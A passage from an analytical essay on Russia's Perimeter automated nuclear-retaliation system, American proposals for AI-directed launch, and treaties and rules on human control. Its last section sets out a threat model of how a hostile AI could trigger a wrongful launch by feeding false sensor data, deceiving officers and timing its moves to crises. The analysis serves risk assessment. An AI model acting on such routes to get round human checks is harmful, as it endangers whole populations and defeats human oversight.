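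For the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They expected this to shrink the difference between the threats. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In their 2026 article, they report a gain in credibility of over 13 points among the public and mention more than 1,000 respondents, so that figure probably comes from the second sample. If so, removing the sentences hardly reduced the gain.

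The MPs, who read the same wording as the second sample, responded differently.

| MPs' average answers | No mention of nuclear weapons | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

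MPs found the automated nuclear threat no more credible than the non-automated one, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when Putin had automated the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that greater uncertainty about a catastrophe made some of them cautious. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

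The public and the MPs also disagreed about accidents. Automation added over 13 points to the first public sample's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake while NATO stayed behind the line. For MPs the difference was under two points and not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. They also argue that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, as in Schelling's example of the climbers.

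That argument has a problem. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if defying it is more dangerous than complying. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived danger of complying by about as much as the perceived danger of defying. Among MPs, the gap between the two narrowed slightly, from about 12 points to 11. By these ratings, automation gave neither group a better reason to back down, yet both became more inclined to do so. Some respondents may have found the automated threat more alarming without weighing the two risks. If so, it would be hard to predict from their answers how a cabinet with weeks to think would react.

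After a Russian nuclear threat, whether automated or explicitly made under human control, members of the public also saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to raise military spending significantly, and gave less support to nuclear disarmament. These reactions were not significantly stronger when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz say this may be because opinions were already close to the end of the scale.

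The experiments tested automation under nearly ideal conditions. Participants knew from intelligence agencies that the system was real and switched on, which is what a state would find hardest to prove. The threat was also meant to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter is meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The results therefore support the idea that automation can make an aggressive threat somewhat more effective. They are much weaker evidence that it would prevent a decapitation strike, where an attacker already has good reason to expect retaliation.

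### The Dead Hand as a public threat

Russian officials and commentators now mention the system openly. The best-known case came in July 2025, during an online quarrel between President Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council. After Trump warned him to watch his words, Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember how dangerous the "fabled" Dead Hand could be, as English-language reports translated it. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case the statements were more than words. He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played the matter down, saying American submarines were on combat duty anyway.

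Medvedev's remark was a very weak commitment. He set no condition, did not claim that anyone had switched the system on, and had no authority to switch it on himself. A system for retaliating after a nuclear attack also does not threaten a country that is not planning one. Trump responded with a military signal, which is closer to the backlash in the British surveys than to backing down.

A better example of the commitment argument appeared in September 2026, just after the reports about the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel and military commentator, told the state news site Vesti that a likely enemy might hope to escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leadership. He said this would never happen, because once the enemy had struck and contact with the leaders was lost, Perimeter would set the strategic forces in motion. He directed his warning at the right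 enemy and stated the conditions, without mentioning an officer who might refuse. But he was speaking as a commentator, so nobody was obliged to act on his warning.

Two weeks later, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, explained the system to its readers, relying largely on Blair and Yarynich.

In November 2026, days after the American, Russian and Chinese leaders signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, Medvedev made another nuclear threat. He argued in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia would consider a nuclear strike (Sanders 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). He added that Putin would "carefully weigh the consequences" first (Cole 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*). This is the opposite of an automated threat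 because it relies on NATO not knowing what Putin would decide.

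## American proposals and the rules on human control

American advocates of automated retaliation argue mainly that the time for a decision is shrinking. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published that August on War on the Rocks, a website about defence and strategy. They suggested that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system that could detect a nuclear attack, choose a response and direct the forces to carry it out. Adam Lowther taught courses on nuclear command and control for the US Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The Air Force's Air University reprinted the article on its website, but this did not make it policy.

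### Lowther and McGiffin's case

Lowther and McGiffin divide the American response to an attack into three stages, which they call detect, decide and direct. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to half an hour or less, and the American system adapted each time. Lowther and McGiffin doubt that it can adapt again, for three main reasons:

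- Hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power at five times the speed of sound. Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, thought one might hit its target six minutes after launch.
- Hypersonic glide vehicles ride up on a ballistic missile, then manoeuvre through the atmosphere at up to 20 times the speed of sound, so the defender may not learn the target until the last few seconds.
- Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes, so radar may miss them. A Russian firm has even marketed a launcher that looks like a shipping container.

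An enemy might use such weapons first against the command system. If leaders can no longer be sure of detecting an attack, choosing a response and sending the order in time, the argument goes, an enemy may start to believe that a surprise attack could succeed. Lowther and McGiffin think the current modernisation programme won't solve this, because it mostly replaces old equipment with newer versions. They set out three alternatives to automation and acknowledge the drawbacks of each.

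| Alternative | What the United States would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger second strike | Build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways | Many Americans die first, the leaders may die too, and a plan already costing $494 billion over ten years has to change radically |
| Preemption | Improve intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first when an attack looks imminent | Controversial, and "antithetical to American values" |
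| Equal danger | Put nuclear missiles close to the enemy, so that it has just as little time, then negotiate | Could be destabilising, and fails if one nuclear power refuses to negotiate |

They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a success for the third alternative. But the American missiles in Europe that preceded the treaty also shortened Soviet leaders' warning time, a pressure that Perimeter reportedly relieved. Putting missiles near Russia or China again might lead to another treaty or persuade their governments to automate retaliation.

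Their fourth option is artificial intelligence. They find it "easily conceivable" that the president will decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching approved response, and direct the forces. As an example of how this might work, they mention a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for software that reasons about how events are related.

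The article is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that a system able to learn would be hard to build because it couldn't rehearse nuclear war the way a program can practice Go, by playing itself millions of times. They also warn against dismissing the fear that designers may lose control of what they create. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy the country chooses.

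They also seem to describe two systems without separating them. In the passage about advance decisions, the machine acts on standing instructions and the president does nothing during the attack. A few paragraphs later, AI assists people and may relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", but a president with at most six minutes to decide still has a fundamental problem. The time limit would hardly matter to a president who had decided in advance, so this second system can only be an adviser. Most of the criticism was about the first system.

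### Beyond Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go well beyond Perimeter and be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would determine the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The two systems would differ considerably even if Perimeter is running in the automatic mode that Khalin describes.

| | Perimeter in automatic mode, as reported | The system that Lowther and McGiffin propose |
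|---|---|---|
| Problem it addresses | Leaders are dead or cut off | Leaders are alive but have too little time |
| Trigger | Nuclear explosions on national territory and a loss of contact | The machine's assessment of incoming weapons |
| Earliest launch | After the first warheads explode | Before any warhead lands |
| Choice of response | None reported | The machine picks from options that the president approved |
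| When it is on | After someone activates it, normally in a crisis | Not stated, but probably all the time |

The last row is an inference from the problem they describe. If the danger is a surprise attack that leaves no time to think, a system that somebody has to switch on during a crisis would not help.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that the proposed American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation before firing. Firing before impact removes the most reliable check in the Soviet system, the requirement that sensors detect a nuclear explosion. Sensors can mistake sunlight for a missile launch, as Soviet satellites reportedly did in 1983, but they are much less likely to report a nuclear explosion that has not happened. In Soviet planners' terms, Lowther and McGiffin were proposing to automate launch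 on warning, whereas the Soviet high command reportedly rejected automating even a much slower kind of retaliation.

Automation would not have made every past false alarm worse. A machine that read the sensors directly and required them to agree would probably have ignored the false missile counts on American displays in June 1980.

A system that chooses among responses might correctly detect an attack but misjudge its size or who launched it. Misidentifying the attacker is more likely in the kinds of attack Lowther and McGiffin describe, such as a cruise missile fired from a container on a cargo ship, because the launch point doesn't show which country fired it. Perimeter, as far as anyone has reported, does not have to identify the attacker.

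### Whether the time has really shrunk

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied on the same website in September 2019 with *Whither Skynet?*. He went through the new Russian weapons one by one and argued that they do not change the strategic balance.

The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so the president would have more time and bombers would have longer to leave their airfields. Its target is harder to predict, but the president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities. It cannot reach the bomber base at Offutt in Nebraska and probably could not get close enough to Washington to kill the leadership. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger, but O'Brien points out that Soviet attack submarines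 could already have brought dozens of them within range during the Cold War. He also notes that Vladimir Putin openly described the new weapons as a way through American missile defences, which implies that Russia built them mainly to make sure its own retaliation would get through.

O'Brien is convincing about Avangard and Poseidon. He says less about the hypersonic cruise missile that Moore described, which would be faster than older cruise missiles. Russia has since put one, the Zircon, into naval service, though a ship or submarine would have to carry it fairly close to the American coast.

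The six-minute figure is weak evidence of any change. Moore used it to estimate the whole flight time of a future weapon, while Lowther and McGiffin use it for the time a president has to decide. That deadline may be intolerable, but presidents have had it for decades. In 2018 Blair put the decision time at six minutes or less with existing missiles, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs, published in 1990, of having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

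An automated system that acts on detection cannot respond to a stealthy cruise missile that no sensor picks up, however fast the system is. AI might find faint traces that people miss, which would be a good reason to use it in the warning system, whether or not it also had authority to launch.

### Whether the United States must answer in minutes

Even if the time to respond has shrunk, a faster response matters only if the United States would lose something by waiting. O'Brien notes that some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack would miss them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field in 2019 that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some variation in warning time because it can always retaliate. He expected this confidence to keep the United States from building such a system.

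Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. That is true, but launching sooner would not stop missiles already in flight. It could only destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired. If it saved lives, it would do so mostly by deterring the attack, and submarines that are sure to survive already provide much of that deterrence.

Lowther (2019) gave a better answer in October, when *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* shifted the argument from the weapons to the communications. The peacetime network, which planners call the "thick line", would probably fail early in an attack, leaving a "thin line" of hardened links that is meant to survive. Lowther fears that both could fail before the president has evaluated the attack and sent an order, leaving the submarines intact but without orders.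 An earlier study by a retired general, a former Air Force acquisition chief and a co-author had also concluded that the system suffered from neglect and needed large-scale modernisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls that modernisation long overdue.

But there are ways to deal with a lost order that don't require a machine that fires within minutes. O'Brien lists several cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that the president could stay aloft for longer. Another is the "letter of last resort", which British prime ministers write by hand for each missile submarine, to be opened if the government is gone. Like Lowther and McGiffin's system, the letter relies on a decision made in advance, but the crew must first satisfy itself that the country has been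 destroyed, and it can take hours or days to do so.

Speed therefore matters only for weapons that an attack could destroy on the ground. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the alarm is false. Missiles in silos can't turn back once launched, so they are the only large part of the American arsenal for which automatic launch on warning would offer much benefit. Washington could instead accept the risk of losing them.

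### Whether a machine could do the job

Horowitz's main technical objection is the lack of data. Developers usually train algorithms on large sets of examples, but no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* goes further, arguing that no current simulation captures how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis, and that the precautionary principle should apply.

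AI has improved enormously since 2019, as Lowther expected when he wrote that its limitations would not necessarily exist "one, five, or ten years hence". Modern systems can reason about situations that are not in their training data, so the lack of real attacks is less of an obstacle to building an automated launch system than it was, though it still makes testing one very difficult. Suppose a system reassesses the warning data once a minute, or about 526,000 times a year. If it wrongly concludes that an attack is under way once in ten million assessments, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 5% a year. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without a mistake. Real errors would tend to come in clusters, which lowers the annual figure, but the trials would be simulations, and nobody could be sure that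 they resembled real conditions.

O'Brien worries more about bad data than scarce data. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to feed misleading information to American sensors. Once even conventional fighting starts, it may attack the satellites and communications links that the nuclear forces also depend on, a problem that analysts call entanglement. A Go program always has the true position of every stone, but a launch system in a war would gradually lose its sensors. If it treated lost data as a sign of attack, a conventional war could trigger a launch, but if it ignored lost data, it might fail to respond to a nuclear attack that began by disabling its sensors. People face the same dilemma, and O'Brien says nobody knows how well they would cope, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better.

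Keeping a person beside the machine does not remove the difficulty, because the person may trust the machine too much. Field describes a study in which pilots told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroborating evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered evidence that had not existed. Horowitz fears that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there is no Petrov at all. These concerns are an argument against automatic systems and against relying too heavily on semi-automatic ones.

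O'Brien would still give AI a large role in intelligence. In 1962 American aircraft or satellites photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If software had connected them in time, American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, could have learned that warheads were probably already there. Warning of that kind arrives days ahead, so it gives leaders far more time than a faster launch would.

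### Lowther's reply and the standing of the proposal

In his October article, Lowther complained that critics had turned the proposal into a straw man. He said the provocative title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four possible solutions. He described an "artificial intelligence-informed" command system, which sounds more like a system that gives advice than one that acts on standing instructions. But he also repeated that the order of the stages might change from detect-decide-direct to decide-detect-direct, and predicted that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders were ruling out.

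He also argued that critics expect AI to be perfect while forgiving people for stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, and that any AI would need the same. This standard is reasonable but hard to combine with the original aim of saving time. If one of the layers is a person who can veto the launch, the system again depends on that person deciding in time. If every layer is a machine, their mistakes have to be independent, which is difficult when they all read the same sensors.

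Despite the criticism, Lowther and McGiffin made their case again in March 2024 in an article called "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

No administration has adopted the proposal, and no serving commander of the nuclear forces is known to have endorsed it. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, took a position closer to Lowther and McGiffin's idea of an AI adviser. He wanted AI to help commanders decide faster, but said it must never make the decision for them. American policy has moved in Cotton's direction, adding more AI to the warning and communications systems while keeping a person in charge of the decision.

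### American policy and law

Whether a rule on human control would forbid automatic mode depends on its wording. A rule that a human must make "the decision" might be satisfied by a president who switched the system on hours earlier, or who approved a list of responses months before, but a rule that a human must carry out the launch would not be satisfied. Some rules cover only AI, and a system like the one Yarynich described, built from sensor thresholds, a test of communication lines and a clock, might contain no AI.

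In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of its nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and that Britain and France had done the same. According to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*, Dean invited China and Russia to follow.

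The British and French commitment, as the United Nations later quoted it, covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This wording would forbid automatic mode because launching a missile is part of executing the decision. It also applies to the warning stage, where Podvig thinks automation is more worrying, though "involvement" there could mean as little as an officer watching a screen. But these are statements of each government's own policy, which a later president or prime minister can change, perhaps without announcing it.

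Congress added a legal basis for human control in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, which Biden signed in December 2024. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the act's section 1638 as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, so it has some reason to present the section favourably. In its account, the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps the use of nuclear weapons, including the final authorisation, under human judgement.

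On that reading, a system that chose and launched a response itself would violate the policy, even if the president had approved the options in advance. An automatic system without AI might fall outside it. The section is part of a binding statute, but declarations of policy in American law usually set a direction for the government without imposing penalties or banning spending, and courts rarely enforce them. A much stricter bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House, would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, whoever was president, but that Congress did not pass it.

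### The Biden–Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, six months after Dean's invitation, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China's leader had joined an American president in saying so.

The statement is valuable mainly because of who made it. It is a weak rule because it mentions only the decision, so a leader could claim to comply by personally switching on an automatic system. It is also a political statement, with no text for parliaments to ratify, no inspections and no procedure for complaints. Biden left office two months later. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of former American arms control official Christopher Ford, calls the statement "low-hanging fruit" because national leaders are very unlikely to want a computer to hold their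 most important power. Ford names Perimeter as the historical counterexample.

A leader who expects to survive has little reason to give the decision to a machine. The statement does not address leaders who expect to be killed in the first minutes of an attack, who may see more reason to do so.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems through which states command their nuclear forces, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" extends the demand to older automatic equipment. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate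 decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

This is the clearest international wording against automatic mode. Defenders of that mode would find it much harder to argue that people keep control and oversight of a system designed to fire when they are dead than to argue that a machine carrying out a standing order does not "initiate" anything.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The opponents gave different reasons, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

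| State | Vote | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Premature to discuss it in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves |
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text missed other risks and ignored differences between states' practices |
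| India | Abstained | None reported |

Britain and France voted against a text that quoted their own promise of human control. They objected to its treatment of AI in the rest of the command system, where the United States also plans to use AI as part of its modernisation. The American, British and French votes therefore do not mean that these governments want machines to launch missiles.

On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to the United Nations. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this time the US delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" of AI. The change suggests that the Trump administration dislikes international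 rules on AI in general, whatever it thinks about human control of nuclear weapons.

Neither resolution is legally binding, and they have led mostly to more meetings. In June 2026 governments and private organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The nuclear resolution also put its subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

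At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. The treaty binds its members, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

The rules in force differ mostly in whom they cover and how much they leave unsaid about a system that somebody switched on earlier.

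| Rule | Covers | Would it forbid automatic mode? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 of the American defence act | United States | Probably, if the system uses AI | It is law, but as a statement of policy |
| British and French policy, and the American policy of 2022 | Each government's own forces | Yes | No, each government can change its own |
| Biden–Xi statement | United States and China | Unclear, since switching the system on could count as the decision | No |
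| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | All nuclear-armed states | Yes, on the most natural reading | No |

### Russia's position

None of these rules restrains Russia, the only state reported to have an automatic mode. Russia voted against both UN resolutions and was not part of the Biden–Xi statement. It called the nuclear resolution premature, but its objection was about where the discussion should take place. As RSIS reports it, Russia did not argue that machines should be allowed to launch.

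Russia may even have endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, have announced or made commitments to it. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, also reserves for the president the decision to use nuclear weapons.

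Automatic mode could be compatible with both. By nearly every account, someone senior has to activate Perimeter before it can do anything. A Russian diplomat could call that activation the president's decision and everything afterwards its execution, in the same way that Lowther and McGiffin describe a president who "will decide ahead of time". A commitment that excluded automatic mode would have to require a human act after the attack begins, as the British and French wording in effect does. Russia is not known to have made such a commitment.

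If Russia promised to keep humans in control of launches, other governments would have trouble checking. The evidence from Kosvinsky Kamen suggests that the same bunker houses both a crew and equipment able to work without one, so outsiders could not tell whether Russia was keeping its promise. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to tell other governments voluntarily how they maintain human control, "without prejudice to national security". Any general staff would withhold on those grounds whether its launch system was set to work without a crew.

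## What a hostile AI would need under each arrangement

A rule on human control protects against a hostile AI only if it makes a launch require some person's consent. The public debate covers four arrangements that differ a good deal in this respect: an order from living leaders, Perimeter in semi-automatic mode, Perimeter in automatic mode, and the AI system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

### Four launch paths

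The table marks each condition as a human decision, a physical event or a machine signal.

| Condition | Order from living leaders (Russia) | Perimeter, semi-automatic | Perimeter, automatic | AI that detects, decides and directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody enables a launch | Human decision: the preliminary command | Human decision: the preliminary command | Human decision: the preliminary command and the choice of mode | Human decision: the president approves responses in advance |
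| Evidence of an attack | Machine signal from satellites and radars, which officers assess | Physical event: nuclear explosions on national territory | Physical event: nuclear explosions on national territory | Machine signal: the AI's own assessment |
| Lost contact with the leaders | Not needed | Machine signal | Machine signal | Not needed |
| Order to launch | Human decision: the supreme commander | Human decision: an officer in a command post | Machine signal | Machine signal |
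| Last human decision | The launch order, or the crews' obedience to it | The officer's, after the explosions | Activation, before any explosion | Approval of the responses, perhaps years earlier |

These labels describe each path when the equipment works. In a wrongful launch, there may have been no explosions, only a false signal from a machine. Perimeter's evidence is still less likely to be wrong than a radar track, because its sensors reportedly detect several different traces of an explosion.

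An order from living leaders involves the most people, and the supreme commander has to decide twice. If Khromov's account of Soviet practice still holds, the leaders also wait for physical explosions before launching.

A hostile AI would have the shortest path to a launch under Lowther and McGiffin's system. In the article that Air University reprinted, the only human decision they clearly require is the president's advance approval. They don't say whether the AI would command missiles directly or send orders to crews, who receive them from people now. A crew might notice that an order makes no sense, but crews train to act on valid orders, and they probably wouldn't know whether a president or a machine had sent it.

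### The arithmetic of a wrongful launch

A wrongful launch happens when every condition on the path holds at once and nobody has attacked. Its probability is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the path. For Perimeter during one crisis:

chance of a wrongful launch = *A* × *E* × *C* × *K*

*A* is the chance that the leaders switch the system on. *E* is the chance that, while it is on, the sensors falsely register nuclear explosions. *C* is the chance that contact with the leaders is also lost, given those false readings, and *K* is the chance that the officer then launches. In automatic mode there is no officer, so *K* is 1.

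Nobody outside Russia knows any of these values. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented chance, per crisis | Officer who complies 9 times in 10 | Officer who complies 1 time in 10 | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: leaders switch the system on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *E*: sensors falsely register explosions | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *C*: contact with the leaders is lost too | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
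| *K*: the officer launches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrongful launch | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The factor by which automation multiplies the risk depends only on how often the officer it replaces would comply with a false prompt, because the other three numbers cancel out. Replacing an officer who would comply nine times in ten multiplies the risk by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, while replacing one who would refuse nine times in ten multiplies it by 10. For an officer who refuses one false prompt in five, the multiple is 1.25. If he refused as reliably as Soviet command centres ignored the mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, it would be about 33.

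The risk itself depends on all four numbers. If leaders were half as likely to switch the system on, the risk would halve in either mode, which is a bigger reduction than the compliant officer provides.

If an AI holds the launch decision, most of these terms disappear, leaving the chance that it orders a launch when nobody has attacked, multiplied by the chance that any crews obey.

### Barrett's fault tree

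In 2016 the risk analyst Anthony Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, drew the conditions for a mistaken Dead Hand launch as a fault tree. This is a diagram that starts with an accident at the top and branches down to the events that could cause it, with each join marked "and" or "or". His tree needs all of the following:

- Russia has a working system.
- Russian leaders perceive a crisis with the United States, or are in a conventional war with it, and switch the system on.
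- The system registers an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, and the command links fail at about the same time.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

The branches underneath give possible causes. The apparent explosion could be a meteoroid or a terrorist's nuclear bomb, if the sensors could not tell it from an American attack. The links could fail through a technical accident, crime or cyberterrorism.

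Barrett gives no probabilities, and the tree rests on several assumptions. He treats the system's existence as uncertain, because Western analysts then disagreed about how much of it the Soviet Union had deployed. It now appears to exist, given what Russian commanders have said since 2011. He assumes that the system is normally off when tension is low. He also includes a person at the last step, who has little information beyond the system's own indications. Removing that step gives a tree for automatic mode.

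In the last box of the diagram, the operator lets a launch proceed, as though it would happen unless he stopped it, but in the text he makes the final decision. The difference matters if he is distracted, frightened or dead, because a launch would then go ahead only if it didn't need his action.

The meteoroid branch is of limited concern because large asteroid explosions over Russia are rare. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with at least a kiloton of energy, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. Russia covers roughly 3% of the planet's surface, so a 20-kiloton explosion should happen above it about once in 30 years, and one within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 16,000. A much bigger asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 without triggering a launch, presumably because Perimeter was not switched on. Still, if sensors mistake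 an asteroid for a nuclear explosion, a person may not be able to correct the error quickly. After an asteroid exploded above the Pacific in October 1990, American satellites registered a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish what it had been.

Barrett's terrorist scenario is worse because a single event meets most of the conditions. Russia is on nuclear alert in a crisis, and its leaders have given an official in a bunker near Moscow the power to launch. Terrorists explode a bomb near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The second blast sets off the sensors, cuts the bunker's links to headquarters and takes radio and television off the air. The official has felt the shock, and his console shows that every condition is met. He can launch for about an hour, and he doesn't know that Washington has been hit too.

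In the invented numbers above, contact failed in one false alarm in ten. After a real explosion near Moscow, contact would almost certainly fail, and the officer would be more likely to comply.

### One crisis, several conditions

A crisis does the same thing more slowly. It makes leaders more likely to switch the system on, overloads or damages communications, and makes officers more likely to believe that an attack has come. Multiplying the average chance of each condition, as though they were independent, therefore greatly underestimates the chance that all of them hold at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country is in crisis 2% of the time.

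| Invented chance at any given moment | In calm | In a crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is on | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| Sensors falsely register an explosion | 0.1% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Contact with the leaders is down | 1% | 20% | 1.4% |

Multiplying the averages gives about 1 in 6 million. The correct method is to multiply the crisis figures together and then by 2%, which gives 1 in 50,000, more than a hundred times higher.

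Living leaders face the same problem. Barrett drew a separate tree for false alarms in the early-warning systems. In it, small anomalies usually do no harm because operators have time to explain them, but in a crisis, any anomaly that takes longer to explain than the leaders have to decide counts as a possible attack. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that putting the forces on high alert as a precaution can escalate a crisis, since the other side may read it as willingness to strike.

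The risk also depends on how long the system is switched on. Suppose false explosion readings and a loss of contact would coincide, on average, once in every 100 years of operation. If leaders switch Perimeter on only after a warning and switch it off half an hour later, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 1.8 million. If they switch it on when a crisis begins and leave it on for two weeks, the chance is about 1 in 2,600. A system that is always on, as the American proposal seems to require, would have a risk of about 1% a year at the same error rate. Barrett points out that if Russia left the Dead Hand on in calm periods, having fewer crises would no longer bring the risk down to zero.

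This arithmetic fits random faults better than it fits a hostile AI, because an AI with some influence over one condition could wait until the others were met. A long period of activation would give it more time to do so. It would not have to cause the crisis, because states get into crises anyway.

### Whether automation spares an AI from capturing people

None of the listed arrangements, including automatic mode, would require a hostile AI to gain lasting control over anyone (capture) to cause a launch. Living leaders have to consent only once, within a few minutes, and a sufficiently convincing false attack might be enough to get that consent. Automation removes the need for one act of consent, the officer's.

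Automation would help a hostile AI less if the AI were good at deception. An officer might catch a clumsy false alarm. But if the AI could produce one that 19 officers in 20 would believe, replacing the officer with a circuit would raise its chances of causing a launch by only about 5%.

Even in automatic mode, Perimeter needs someone senior to switch it on and sensors to register nuclear explosions. An AI that could arrange a real nuclear explosion in Russia would already have gained control of a bomb or provoked somebody into using one, so it would hardly need Perimeter to start a catastrophe. Without a real explosion, it would need false readings from different kinds of sensor and a loss of contact while the system was on.

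Requiring leaders to activate the system is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the AI does not have to persuade them to do it. They might switch it on for their own reasons in any severe crisis. They would then be consenting to a rule rather than a specific launch, probably believing the rule will never come into effect. An officer who is asked to launch, by contrast, can doubt the particular alarm in front of him.

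Podvig's concern about the earlier steps applies here. If the leaders issue the preliminary command whenever software reports an attack, their decision becomes as mechanical as the officer's might be. If neither exercises judgment, a hostile AI would have to fool only machines, although it would still need evidence of explosions. Perimeter may also make it harder for an AI to cause a launch by sending leaders a false warning, because leaders who trust the system can wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing.

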